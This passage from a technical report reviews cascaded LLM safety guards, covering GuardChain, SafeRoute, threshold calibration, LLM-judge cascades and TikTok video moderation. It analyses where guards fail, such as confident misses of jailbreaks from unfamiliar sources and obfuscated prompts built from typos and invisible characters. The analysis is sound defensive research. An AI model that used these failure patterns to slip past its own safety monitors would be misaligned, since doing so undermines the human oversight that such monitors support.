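*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* shows how confident errors affect a whole cascade. Its pipeline, GuardChain, screens prompts for jailbreaks in three stages. A regex filter first looks for suspicious text patterns. LightGBM, a set of decision trees that runs on a CPU, then scores each remaining prompt using word and character-sequence frequencies, plus eight features such as length and punctuation. It allows prompts scoring below 0.35, blocks those above 0.65 and escalates the rest to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a GPU.

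The researchers combined nine public sources into 43,523 prompts, 55% of them malicious. For the first test, they split these at random into training and test data. The second test used the same prompts with added typos, invisible characters and substitutions such as "3" for "e". For the third, they trained the CPU classifiers on four of the sources and tested them on the other five. Each cell below gives the F1 score and the average latency.

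| Test | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | Full pipeline | Share sent to Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 0.968, 49.4 ms | 0.960, 24.3 ms | 0.911, 32.8 ms | 1.9% |
| Obfuscated prompts | 0.948, 65.7 ms | 0.927, 24.3 ms | 0.942, 39.0 ms | 3.8% |
| New sources | 0.412, 49.4 ms | 0.981, 24.3 ms | 0.573, 42.8 ms | 20.3% |

On familiar sources, LightGBM alone missed 4.1% of attacks and flagged 2.5% of harmless prompts. The full pipeline did worse than either of its models alone. The regex filter is the most likely cause, since it decided 18% of the prompts and F1 was already down to 0.909 with just the filter and LightGBM. The pipeline was also slower than Mamba alone, because LightGBM takes twice as long per prompt as Mamba. But the paper estimates, based on cloud prices, that LightGBM costs $2.77 per million requests and Mamba costs $6.80.

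The third test is the important one for calibration. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words that were absent from its training data, so it scored many unfamiliar attacks as harmless with high confidence. The pipeline missed 1,910 of the 3,196 attacks (60%), while Mamba alone missed about 80 of them. Another CPU classifier, a support vector machine, caught only 27% of these attacks even though it had been calibrated by fitting its scores to observed frequencies.

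At most 1,910 attacks can have bypassed the escalation band because LightGBM scored them as harmless with high confidence. The paper reports 2,307 (72.2%), but that is the number of attacks the pipeline misses without Mamba. Mamba caught 397 of those, which must therefore have been inside the band.

The comparison may also be too favourable to Mamba. The study used one Mamba checkpoint for every test, and its training data may have included prompts from the five "new" sources. This could make a big difference, since Gemma-2B, another model in the study, had an F1 of 0.795 on these sources after training on the other four and 0.997 after training on all nine. The test also had only 100 harmless prompts, of which Mamba wrongly flagged 42 and the pipeline 7.

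The estimated saving on new sources is also too high. The paper's pipeline cost of $3.58 per million requests includes running Mamba on each escalated prompt but omits the LightGBM check that came before. Adding that check raises the cost to about $4.15, which is 39% less than Mamba alone rather than 47% less.

Widening the escalation band helped only when the first stage was making mistakes near the band's edges. On familiar sources, raising the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 changed F1 by 0.001. On new sources, the same change raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 and latency from 39.4 to 42.9 ms. The result for obfuscated prompts is unclear, because F1 is about 0.94 at either margin in one table but 0.35 and 0.43 in an appendix, for what appears to be the same test.

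On toxicity, the same change of margin raised latency by more than a quarter. The wider band left LightGBM unable to allow anything on its own, so it escalated 99.5% of cases. The reported F1 still rose from 0.773 to 0.797, which is hard to reconcile with Mamba's F1 of 0.301 on toxicity when used alone. The paper uses more than one version of F1 for this task, so the latency figures are more trustworthy.

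### Scores bunched at 0 and 1

A threshold can only separate cases whose scores differ. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. Suppose 3% of traffic scores 1, 0.2% scores in between and the rest scores 0. The operator can then escalate between 3% and 3.2% of traffic, or all of it. Temperature scaling can't help, because cases with equal scores would still have equal scores after it.

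Some of these ties may be due to rounding. In single precision, a computer stores a probability of 0.99999999 as exactly 1, although the difference between the two logits may still distinguish that case from others stored as 1. Operators can avoid ties caused by this rounding by setting thresholds on the logit difference.

But reasoning can also worsen the ranking of the highest-scoring cases. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify text and tested it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1% it lowered average recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. The researchers also measured the probability of "unsafe" that the model would give if stopped after each token of reasoning. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%. Across the model's false positives, the average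 probability rose steadily during reasoning, so the mistakes ended up with the same extreme scores as the correct verdicts.

This matters less if the first stage is allowed more false positives. The reasoning model's recall rose to 46.0% at a false positive rate of 5%. Chegini and colleagues also improved another model, QwQ-32B, by telling it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. Its recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, though it still did better without reasoning.

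Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 creates even more ties. When QwQ-32B answered without reasoning, its stated confidence gave an average recall of 10.0% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 30.6% for its token probabilities. Recall from stated confidence was zero on five of the nine datasets. The two scores ranked cases similarly overall, but the stated numbers were too coarse to set a strict threshold.

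### When to reset the thresholds

An operator often sets a threshold so that only a small share of a sample of harmless prompts exceeds it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a limit on the sampling error. With $m$ harmless prompts, the true false positive rate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

above its target, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 1.4 percentage points. The bound is conservative, and the error is usually smaller. But it only holds if live traffic resembles the sample, and it does not limit the miss rate at all.

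Live traffic often differs from the sample. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated harmless prompts can be quite unlike what real users write, so a threshold may have a very different false positive rate in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail with a threshold that raised no alerts on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On harmless replies to new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% for the first model and 35.9% for the second. Raising the threshold high enough to avoid alerts on the original replies had also cut the number of harmful replies caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

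A classifier with a poor threshold may still separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. *SpecGuard* (2026), which detects hidden triggers planted in a model, found that scores for normal cases shifted between tasks such as coding and summarisation, but triggered cases still stood out in every task. The paper recommends recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each task.

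If only the base rate changes, the operator can calculate the new thresholds. If the share of harmful traffic triples but harmful and harmless exchanges look the same as before, the odds of harm at every score roughly triple. In the running example, the lower threshold on the old scores should then fall from 0.00033 to 0.00011, and the upper one from 0.088 to 0.031.

This kind of correction can greatly increase escalation. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a classifier on a dataset of user queries, some of them outside the system's scope. When the share of out-of-scope queries rose to 30%, the precision of the old policy fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the classifier then classified only 45.5% of queries without escalating them.

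Updating a model can also invalidate a threshold. A new first stage might rank cases just as well as the old one but give less extreme scores, which would have the same effect as the temperature of 2 above. The same can happen to a probe when developers update the model whose activations it reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a frozen threshold as damaged if the update at least doubles or at least halves its false positive rate. A lower false positive rate can mean that the probe now flags less of everything, including harm.

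Without labels, operators can watch for changes in traffic by comparing recent scores with older ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does this by measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. It calibrated its alarm on only 50 streams of unchanged traffic, which makes the alarm level noisy. Real traffic also arrives in sessions and bursts that can set off false alarms, so the paper advises operators to investigate alarms rather than act on them automatically.

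Such monitoring can't detect a change in which cases count as harmful if the scores stay the same, as when an operator tightens its content policy. The operator then needs fresh labels to fix the thresholds. In tests in *Available Guardrails*, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 after a 5% shift of this kind, but the classifier decided only about half as many cases. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated classifier decided no cases.

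## Is low confidence the right reason to escalate?

Escalating a case helps only when the first stage gets it wrong and the second stage gets it right, and it does harm when the reverse is true. One objection to escalating by confidence is therefore that the first stage's confidence is at best an estimate of how likely that stage is to be right, and doesn't directly measure how likely the second stage is to be right.

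### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the rule that an ideal gate would follow. Suppose all errors are equally bad and one escalation costs as much as $c$ errors. If $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ are the probabilities that the first and second stage classify case $x$ correctly, the gate should escalate when

$$a_2(x) - a_1(x) > c$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.1. On one exchange, the first stage is 55% likely to be right and the second stage 60%. On another, the figures are 80% and 99%. A confidence gate would escalate the 55% exchange before the 80% one, but only the 80% one gains more than $c$ from escalation. The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between $a_2 - a_1$ and $c$, which is 0.05 for escalating the 55% exchange and 0.09 for not escalating the 80% one.

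Confidence works as well as the ideal rule if the cases the first stage is least likely to get right are also the ones that gain most from escalation. This is certain if the second stage is equally accurate on every case. It can also be true when both stages are less accurate on the same cases, as long as the second stage's accuracy falls more slowly. For example, if the first stage is 99% accurate on easy cases and 60% on hard ones, and the second stage is 99% and 90% accurate, escalation adds 30 percentage points of accuracy on the hard cases and none on the easy ones.

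When misses and false blocks are not equally bad, the gate should compare expected losses instead of accuracies. If the second stage's error rates $m$ and $f$ are the same for every case, those losses depend only on the probability of harm, and the two thresholds derived earlier are the ideal rule.

Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three settings in which confidence can fail. The second stage may be a specialist. If it was trained mainly on English, for example, a confidence gate may send it Welsh prompts that it classifies worse than the first stage would. The labels may also be noisy. If annotators would split evenly on whether a joke is hateful, no classifier can match the label more than half the time, so escalating the joke uses more compute without improving accuracy. Finally, the data may change, which can leave the first stage confidently wrong. This happened to LightGBM when it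 scored unfamiliar jailbreaks as harmless.

Their remedy is to train a small extra model on labelled examples that both stages have classified. This model can predict either the second stage's advantage directly or the second stage's confidence, from which the gate then subtracts the first stage's confidence. Either way, the gate can estimate how the second stage would do without running it. In all three settings, this could do significantly better than confidence alone.

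### How much a cascade can gain

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, express a cascade's accuracy as a simple identity:

$$A_{\text{cascade}} = A_1 + e\,\Delta$$

A cascade's accuracy is $A_1 + e\Delta$, where $A_1$ is the first stage's accuracy on all cases, $e$ is the escalation rate, and $\Delta$ is how much more accurate the second stage is than the first on the escalated cases. The cascade is therefore more accurate than its first stage alone only if $\Delta$ is positive. It is more accurate than its second stage alone only if the first stage is more accurate than the second on the cases it keeps. A cheap first stage that is less accurate on every kind of case can save money, but it can't make the cascade more accurate than the second stage alone.

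Rafe and Das tested this with small models that return a probability for each allowed answer. They used two benchmarks, one of synthetic business decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice, and CLINC-150, in which requests to a virtual assistant must go to one of 150 handlers. They chose each threshold for accuracy on held-out data. In their main comparison of 28 cascades, six scored higher than the better of their two stages. The gains were at most 1.3 percentage points, and all their confidence intervals included zero.

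Further cascades with Qwen models as the second stage produced two statistically clear gains, but both came from combining weak stages. The larger one raised accuracy by 5.3 points to 73.8%. Much of that gain was due to formatting, because the second stage often wrote answers that the parser rejected. With a more lenient parser, the second stage alone would have scored 90.7%.

The cascades' cost savings were more convincing than their accuracy gains. On CLINC-150, a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of requests escalated 30% of them to Gemma 4 31B. This cascade matched Gemma's 94.2% accuracy at 37% of the cost of using Gemma alone. But another cascade cost 7.5 times as much as its second stage alone because its first stage was so slow.

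Accuracy is the wrong measure to use in the identity for a safety cascade. In the worked example from the first section, the first stage alone is 95.1% accurate if it blocks everything it flags. It escalates 5% of exchanges, and on those the second stage is 96.9 points more accurate, so the cascade's accuracy is 95.1 + 0.05 × 96.9 = 99.9%. But a service that allowed everything would also be 99.9% accurate, since only one exchange in a thousand is harmful. The cascade also lowers recall from 95% to 85.5%. The identity holds for any loss that adds up over cases, so an operator can instead use it with a weighted sum of misses and false blocks.

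### SafeRoute

Lee and colleagues built SafeRoute to try to predict the second stage's advantage for guard models, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B as the small guard and Llama Guard 3 8B as the large one. They call SafeRoute a router, but this report classes it as a cascade with a learned gate because the small guard runs on every case.

In one example, the small guard flags an exchange about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman* as harmful, and the large guard correctly clears it. Such corrections are rare. On the test portion of WildGuardMix, a set of labelled prompts and responses, the small guard had an F1 score of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. An oracle with access to the right answers, which used the large guard only to correct the small one's mistakes, would have scored 0.810 while using the large guard's verdict on 86 of 1,689 cases (5.09%). The oracle beats the large guard by so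 much because the small guard is right about many cases that the large guard gets wrong.

To train the gate, Lee and colleagues ran both guards on the training portion of WildGuardMix. They labelled a case 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large one right, and 0 otherwise. Because few cases were labelled 1, they used a language model to write seven paraphrases of each example and gave the two labels roughly equal weight in each training batch.

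The gate is a three-layer neural network. Its input is the small guard's final-layer hidden state at the last token, which the guard also uses to produce its classification. The guard already computes this state, so the gate adds little computation. When Lee and colleagues took the input from a separate text encoder instead, the gate overfitted badly.

This balancing makes the gate's scores overstate the chance that escalation would help, so the threshold has to be set using a sweep or an escalation budget.

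The researchers measured how well each gate picked out the cases with label 1, again using the F1 score. This routing F1 measures the gate's choices, not the cascade's safety verdicts.

| Test set | Learned gate | Entropy rule | Entropy rule after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.543 | 0.295 | 0.105 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.505 | 0.311 | 0.164 |
| ToxicChat | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
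| OpenAI Moderation | 0.350 | 0.417 | 0.263 |
| XSTest | 0.499 | 0.247 | 0.068 |
| HarmBench | 0.512 | 0.409 | 0.193 |
| Average | 0.496 | 0.347 | 0.166 |

Lee and colleagues report that the cascade's safety verdicts were about as good as the large guard's, and that the learned gate increased latency less than any of the other gates did. The learned gate escalated most often on attacks that use persuasion, as did the oracle. It escalated least on attacks generated by the GCG algorithm, possibly because the small guard's training data included many of them.

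OpenAI Moderation is the exception, because the learned gate did worse than plain entropy on it, and did so again when Granite Guardian 3 8B replaced the larger Llama Guard (0.326 against 0.364). The gate was trained only on WildGuardMix, and Lee and colleagues warn that its performance depends heavily on how well the training data covers cases near the boundary between easy and hard. Unfamiliar data can't be the whole explanation, since ToxicChat, XSTest and HarmBench weren't in the training data either. Operators would still have to test such a gate on their own traffic and retrain it after replacing either guard.

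The objection to confidence also applies, in a weaker form, to SafeRoute. Its gate uses only the small guard's activations, so it can learn which kinds of case the large guard usually corrects, but it has no access to how the large guard would classify a particular case. When Lee and colleagues added the large guard's activations, the gate became more accurate, but the system became slower than running the large guard on everything.

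The paper also proves a limit on how far the learned gate can fall short of the oracle:

$$R_{\text{gate}} \le R_{\text{oracle}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{gate and oracle disagree})}$$

$R$ is the average cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and $M$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two guards' losses. Under the theorem, a perfect gate would match the oracle, but the limit is loose for a realistic gate. A gate that never escalates disagrees with the oracle on 5.09% of WildGuardMix cases, so its loss is within $0.23M$ of the oracle's. SafeRoute's routing F1 of 0.543 implies that it disagrees with the oracle on between 3% and 9% of cases, which gives a limit between $0.18M$ and $0.29M$. The theorem alone therefore can't establish that the learned gate is better than never escalating.

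### Why temperature scaling seemed to hurt

The entropy rule's average routing F1 fell from 0.347 to 0.166 after temperature scaling, but Lee and colleagues kept the cutoff at 0.5 bits instead of adjusting it to the new scores. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so the drop doesn't mean that calibration makes a gate worse.

On the original scores, that cutoff escalates every case where the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" differ by less than about 2.1. When the logits are divided by a temperature $T$, it escalates every case where they originally differed by less than about $2.1T$. For an overconfident guard, $T$ is above 1, so the cutoff escalates more cases, including ones that the small guard was already getting right.

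This can be checked using routing F1, which is twice the number of useful escalations divided by the sum of all escalations and all cases that would benefit from escalation. A wider band includes every case in the narrower one, so it can't contain fewer useful escalations. F1 on WildGuardMix still fell from 0.295 to 0.105, so the rescaled rule must have escalated at least 2.8 times as many cases as the original entropy rule. Escalating every case would have scored 0.097, which is nearly as high. By the same arithmetic, the learned gate escalated at most about 14% of cases and the original entropy rule at most about 29%, while the rescaled rule could have escalated as many as 92%.

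The fixed cutoff also makes it hard to tell how much of SafeRoute's lead over plain entropy comes from better ranking. The 0.5-bit cutoff is only a convention, and another might have given the entropy rule a higher score. Comparing SafeRoute and the entropy rule at equal escalation rates, across a range of cutoffs, would settle this.

### Two tests with LLM judges

Researchers have also tested confidence gates on LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, often by picking the better of two. Two papers from 2026 report very different results.

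In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) used a cascade with CLM-v0.1-8B, an open model that compares embeddings of the candidate answers, as the first stage and Qwen3-32B as the second. On RewardBench, CLM picked the better answer for 54.9% of pairs and Qwen for 86.8%, while guessing would be right half the time. CLM's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23 to 40 percentage points across six benchmarks. Scaling with a single temperature of about 20 reduced its expected calibration error to 6.2% or less on all six.

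Good calibration didn't produce a useful gate. Nandakishore set the threshold to retain at least 97% of Qwen's accuracy, and the gate then escalated between 92% and 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On RewardBench it escalated 93.3% of pairs, and the cascade's accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 84.8% when the same number of pairs were escalated at random. On RM-Bench, random escalation was slightly better, at 74.9% against 74.1%. A judge that is right about half the time is well calibrated if it always reports a confidence near 50%, but such scores hardly help to choose which cases to escalate.

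*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger first stage. Jev is a commercial model that returns label probabilities without writing text, and it cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments in the paper's tests. The second stage, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost about $12 for the same number. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, for 41% of the fee.

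Li and colleagues also compared the two stages on the cases where Jev was confident, which is the comparison the ideal rule requires. On 3,744 items where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%, so escalating those items would not have improved accuracy. Jev's confidence contained no direct information about GPT-6, but it still identified a group of items on which GPT-6 had no advantage.

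The results don't really conflict, because Jev's confidence separated its reliable verdicts from its doubtful ones and CLM's barely did. Even with Jev, the saving depended on the task. On two new sets of harder questions, where Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. For those sets, Li and colleagues chose each threshold from 100 local labels, using a cautious lower bound on accuracy instead of the best estimate. They calculate that with about 100 labels, using the lower bound cuts the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

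### What a fair test needs

Escalating cases to a better model usually helps even when the gate chooses them badly. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, therefore compare every gate with random escalation at the same rate. Their own gate uses semantic entropy. The small model answers each question ten times, a second program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the gate escalates the question if the answers are spread over many groups. They tested this gate on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Gemma 3 1B as the small model and Gemma 3 12B as the large one.

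Escalating a given share of cases at random closes, on average, the same share of the accuracy gap between the two stages. This lets readers compare gates from different papers.

| First stage and second stage | Task | Cases escalated | Accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM, Qwen3-32B | RewardBench | 93% | 96% |
| CLM, Qwen3-32B | RM-Bench | 95% | 92% |
| Jev, GPT-6 | JudgeBench | 65% | 94% |
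| Jev, GPT-6 | Two new sets of hard questions | 74% | 100% |
| 1.9-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4 31B | CLINC-150 | 30% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 29% | 86% |

By this measure, every gate in the table except CLM's did much better than chance. SafeRoute's results can't be compared with chance in the same way, because its random baseline used the large guard for half of all cases, regardless of how often the learned gate escalated.

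Beating random escalation doesn't prove that a gate needs the first stage's confidence, since the confidence score might only be detecting questions that look hard. Pishehvar and colleagues were nearly misled by this. They measured how well semantic entropy predicted a small model's mistakes using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. On synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy scored 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another, but a count of the digits and operations in the question, which requires no model, scored 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, semantic entropy scored 0.871 and a difficulty measure only 0.649, even though that measure used the number of steps in the worked solution. A second sample of GSM8K problems gave similar results. For a guard model, a comparable control might be the prompt's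 length, language or topic.

Results also depend on what the gate is supposed to predict. On GSM8K, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting which cases the small model got wrong, but 0.734 for predicting which cases the small model got wrong and the large model got right. Only the lower figure measures whether escalation would help. Difficulty itself predicted this barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.522. Escalation helps most on questions of intermediate difficulty, because the small model already gets the easy ones right and the large model also fails on the hardest ones.

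Pishehvar and colleagues also tested the original objection directly, by checking whether the small model's semantic entropy could predict the large model's mistakes. It could to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.639, but the difficulty measure did about as well, at 0.633. The small model's uncertainty thus seems to predict the large model's mistakes mostly because the same questions are hard for both.

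A benchmark may also leave little room for a gate to improve accuracy. On the synthetic arithmetic, even an oracle would have been only 2.1 points more accurate than the large model alone. On GSM8K the difference would have been 8.8 points, and the semantic entropy gate achieved half of that by escalating 56% of questions. Total accuracy does not show that the small model had already answered 13.5% of those escalated questions correctly, or that the large model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 4.3% of them.

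Finally, a fair test has to include the compute used to produce the escalation signal. Generating ten answers per question with the small model, plus the escalated calls, takes 39% more compute than using the large model for every question, if compute is proportional to parameter count. With five answers per question, the cascade could match or beat the large model's accuracy with slightly less compute. Guard models avoid the extra compute when the gate uses their ordinary scores, because a single pass produces both the verdict and the confidence.

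Apart from SafeRoute, none of these experiments involved moderation. They tested judging, question answering and request sorting, and they weighted all errors equally, whereas a safety cascade has to find rare harmful cases that may be written to fool the first stage. The closest test of such deception used RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is written more elaborately than the right one. On these pairs, Li and colleagues found that Jev trailed GPT-6 by 13.5 points. Jev's confidence also predicted its mistakes less well, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when both answers were written in the same style.

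## How much do cascades of separate guard models save?

Frequent escalation can cancel most of a cascade's savings. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested a cascade of two guard models, an encoder with 147 million parameters followed by YuFeng-XGuard, which has 8 billion. The encoder escalates a case when its confidence in its own verdict falls below a threshold. The test data came from PolyGuard, a multilingual set of prompts and responses, and the scores are F1 on the unsafe class.

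| Set-up | Prompts escalated | F1 on prompts | Responses escalated | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| XGuard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

At the higher threshold, the cascade escalates 62% of prompts and closes 76% of the F1 gap between the two models on prompts. Escalating the same share at random would close very roughly 62% (F1 doesn't average the way accuracy does), so the encoder's confidence helps only a little. A slightly larger encoder from the same paper, with 209 million parameters, closes about 30% of the gap on both prompts and responses without escalating anything.

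Minko and colleagues don't report the cascade's total running time, but they give the time each model takes. Handling one request at a time on an A100 GPU, the encoder takes 0.020 seconds per request and XGuard takes 0.051. With 62% of prompts escalated, the cascade averages 0.020 + 0.62 × 0.051 = 0.052 seconds, slightly longer than running XGuard alone on every prompt. With 43% escalated, it averages 0.042 seconds, a saving of 18%.

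Timing single requests probably overstates the encoder's share of the compute, because a small model leaves much of a large GPU idle. If compute is instead proportional to parameter count, the encoder uses less than 2% as much as XGuard, and the savings rise to 36% and 55%. The higher threshold therefore saves between nothing and about a third, with an F1 on prompts 4.7 points below XGuard's. A cascade can save more when its second stage is slower. WildGuard, which is about as big as XGuard, took 0.744 seconds per request, and escalating 62% of prompts to it would save 35% of the time.

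### When the first stage is the slow one

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) placed a set of decision trees, run on a CPU, in front of a 322-million-parameter encoder run on an accelerator chip. The test questions were in Chinese and about law and compliance, where a harmless question may well mention a crime. The table shows the results for 635 of these questions at increasing confidence thresholds.

| Threshold | Escalated | Accuracy | False positive rate | Reported latency | Latency with both stages counted |
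|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (trees alone) | 0% | 97.17% | 2.52% | 10.5 ms | 10.5 ms |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.32% | 2.52% | 11.5 ms | 12.3 ms |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.58% | 0% | 14.3 ms | 17.8 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.58% | 0% | 17.4 ms | 23.8 ms |
| 1.00 (encoder alone) | 100% | 98.90% | 0.42% | 21.8 ms | 21.8 ms |

The reported latencies fit a calculation that counts only the encoder's time for each escalated question, although the trees have already run on it. The last column adds the trees' time. At a threshold of 0.80, this reduces the time saved over the encoder alone from 34% to 18%, and at 0.90 the cascade is slower than the encoder alone.

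Both columns also leave out the time needed to compute the features that the trees read. In a live test on 130 questions, the first stage took 38.9 ms with this step included, while the encoder took 21.8 ms. The cascade escalated only seven questions, yet it averaged 41.6 ms, almost twice as long as the encoder alone. Each escalation also took 28.8 ms to hand the question to the chip, and it is unclear whether the encoder would need this handover when run alone. If it did, it would take 50.6 ms, and the cascade would take 18% less time.

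The cascade might cut the bill even while making users wait longer, because it didn't use the accelerator for 95% of the questions, and CPU time is usually cheaper than accelerator time.

### Video moderation at TikTok

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger saving from a cascade that TikTok runs on live video. The second stage is LLaVA, a language model that also takes images, built here on a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers fine-tuned it to answer whether a video breaks a given rule and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

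The first stage, called a router, is a one-sided gate based on similarity. TikTok keeps a bank of known high-risk videos (seeds). An embedding model turns each new video into a vector, and the gate escalates the video if its vector is close enough to a seed's. A clustering algorithm proposes some of the seeds by finding dense groups of similar videos, and annotators pick others. When a new kind of harmful video starts to spread, TikTok can add a few seeds without retraining anything.

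Wang and colleagues describe this router as unsupervised and say it needs no labelled data. But in the paper they cite for it, *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the embedding model on 430 million videos, 230 million of which have detailed labels. Training pulls two videos' vectors together if the videos share a risk label and pushes them apart if the labels differ, even when the videos look alike. This took 20 days on 32 GPUs. Perhaps "unsupervised" refers only to adding seeds, or the cascade uses another embedding model.

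For the offline test, Wang and colleagues drew 50,000 videos from the router's output and had annotators label them. The fine-tuned LLaVA reached an F1 of 61.3 at its best threshold, and a conventional video classifier reached 36.8. Sampling from the router's output is the right way to test a second stage, and the researchers sampled the moderation part of the training data the same way. But the sample excludes any harmful videos that the router failed to send on to the second stage.

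In a live A/B test on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on an average of 41% more videos, with increases from 22% to 66%. Precision improved by 19%. The router removed 97.5% of traffic before the second stage. Wang and colleagues put the compute used at 1.5% of what running LLaVA on everything would take, which is hard to reconcile with escalating 2.5% of videos. Unless escalated videos take less compute than average, the figure should be at least 2.5%, plus whatever the router uses.

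The saving would be huge even if that figure were several times higher, but it is measured against a system that Wang and colleagues considered too expensive to deploy. The cascade may well have cost more to run than the conventional classifiers it improved on, in which case TikTok was paying extra for better moderation.

It is unclear how much harm the router misses, because Wang and colleagues list missed detections as a limitation but give no miss rate. Liang and colleagues tested a retrieval system of this kind on three harmful trends totaling 486 videos. It found more than 95% of the videos in each trend, while a classification model found less than 3%. TikTok already had seeds for these trends, though, so the result doesn't show how well the router catches harm that resembles no seed.

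### Is the second stage really better?

A bigger model doesn't always moderate better. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA had an F1 of 31.3 on TikTok's videos, below the conventional classifier's 36.8.

The ranking of text guards can depend on the dataset. Minko and colleagues found that NemotronGuardV2, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher than their 147-million-parameter encoder on prompts from Aegis 2.0, another safety benchmark (86.3 against 80.2), but lower on PolyGuard's prompts (57.5 against 66.2). An operator who chose it as a second stage because of its Aegis score could make moderation worse in other languages. Llama 4 Guard, with 12 billion parameters, scored below the encoder on prompts in all three of the paper's benchmarks.

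*CT0* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that classifies a request in one pass and writes out an answer only when the classifier is unsure. On tasks where one of the two modes was clearly better, this cascade scored between them. For detecting refusals, the one-pass classifier was nearly perfect, and the cascade scored 14.2 points lower. For judging the results of penetration tests, writing was the better mode, and the cascade scored 8.3 points lower than writing alone.

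A second stage that is worse on average can still be useful if the gate finds the cases where the second stage is better. SafeRoute's learned gate was one attempt at this. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict how much the second stage would improve on the first stage's score. This model identified cases worth escalating even within groups where the second stage's scores were worse on average.

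### Reasoning guards as a second stage

A guard that reasons before giving a verdict seems a natural second stage, since it is slow and supposedly more careful. Na tested whether the reasoning helps by training the same model in two ways on 127,465 examples, each with a written chain of reasoning and a verdict. One version learned to write both, and the other only the verdict.

With Llama-3.2-1B as the base, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With T5, an older kind of model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97, though Na gives this result less weight because the architecture may be bad at generating verdicts after a long text. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder, on the verdicts alone, and it scored 82.90. GuardReasoner-1B, a published reasoning guard trained on the same examples, scored 82.05 and needs roughly 100 times as much computation.

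Na's explanation is that the guard settles on a verdict before it starts to reason. When Na sampled the reasoning again and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. This alone doesn't prove the explanation, because the reasoning could be correcting the same wrong initial verdict in every sample. A probe on the model's activations gives more direct evidence. Its average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

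The gap was wider at a strict threshold with a 1% false positive rate, where LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. These two models differ in size and architecture, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Chegini and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested one base model with and without reasoning and found that recall was lower with it.

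A second-stage guard needs to work well at strict thresholds. Suppose the first stage escalates 5% of harmless traffic, and the operator is willing to block 0.1% of all harmless traffic. The second stage can then flag at most 2% of the harmless cases it receives, which are harder than average. A reasoning guard whose scores cluster at 0 and 1 may be unable to meet this limit without losing most of its recall.

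Na's averages cover whole benchmarks, however, and a second stage receives only the cases that are difficult for the first. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that combine several rules or take several steps to apply, and escalated cases could often involve such policies. Before paying a hundred times as much for reasoning, an operator could run the same guard with and without it on a sample of escalated traffic.

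### Does a third stage pay?

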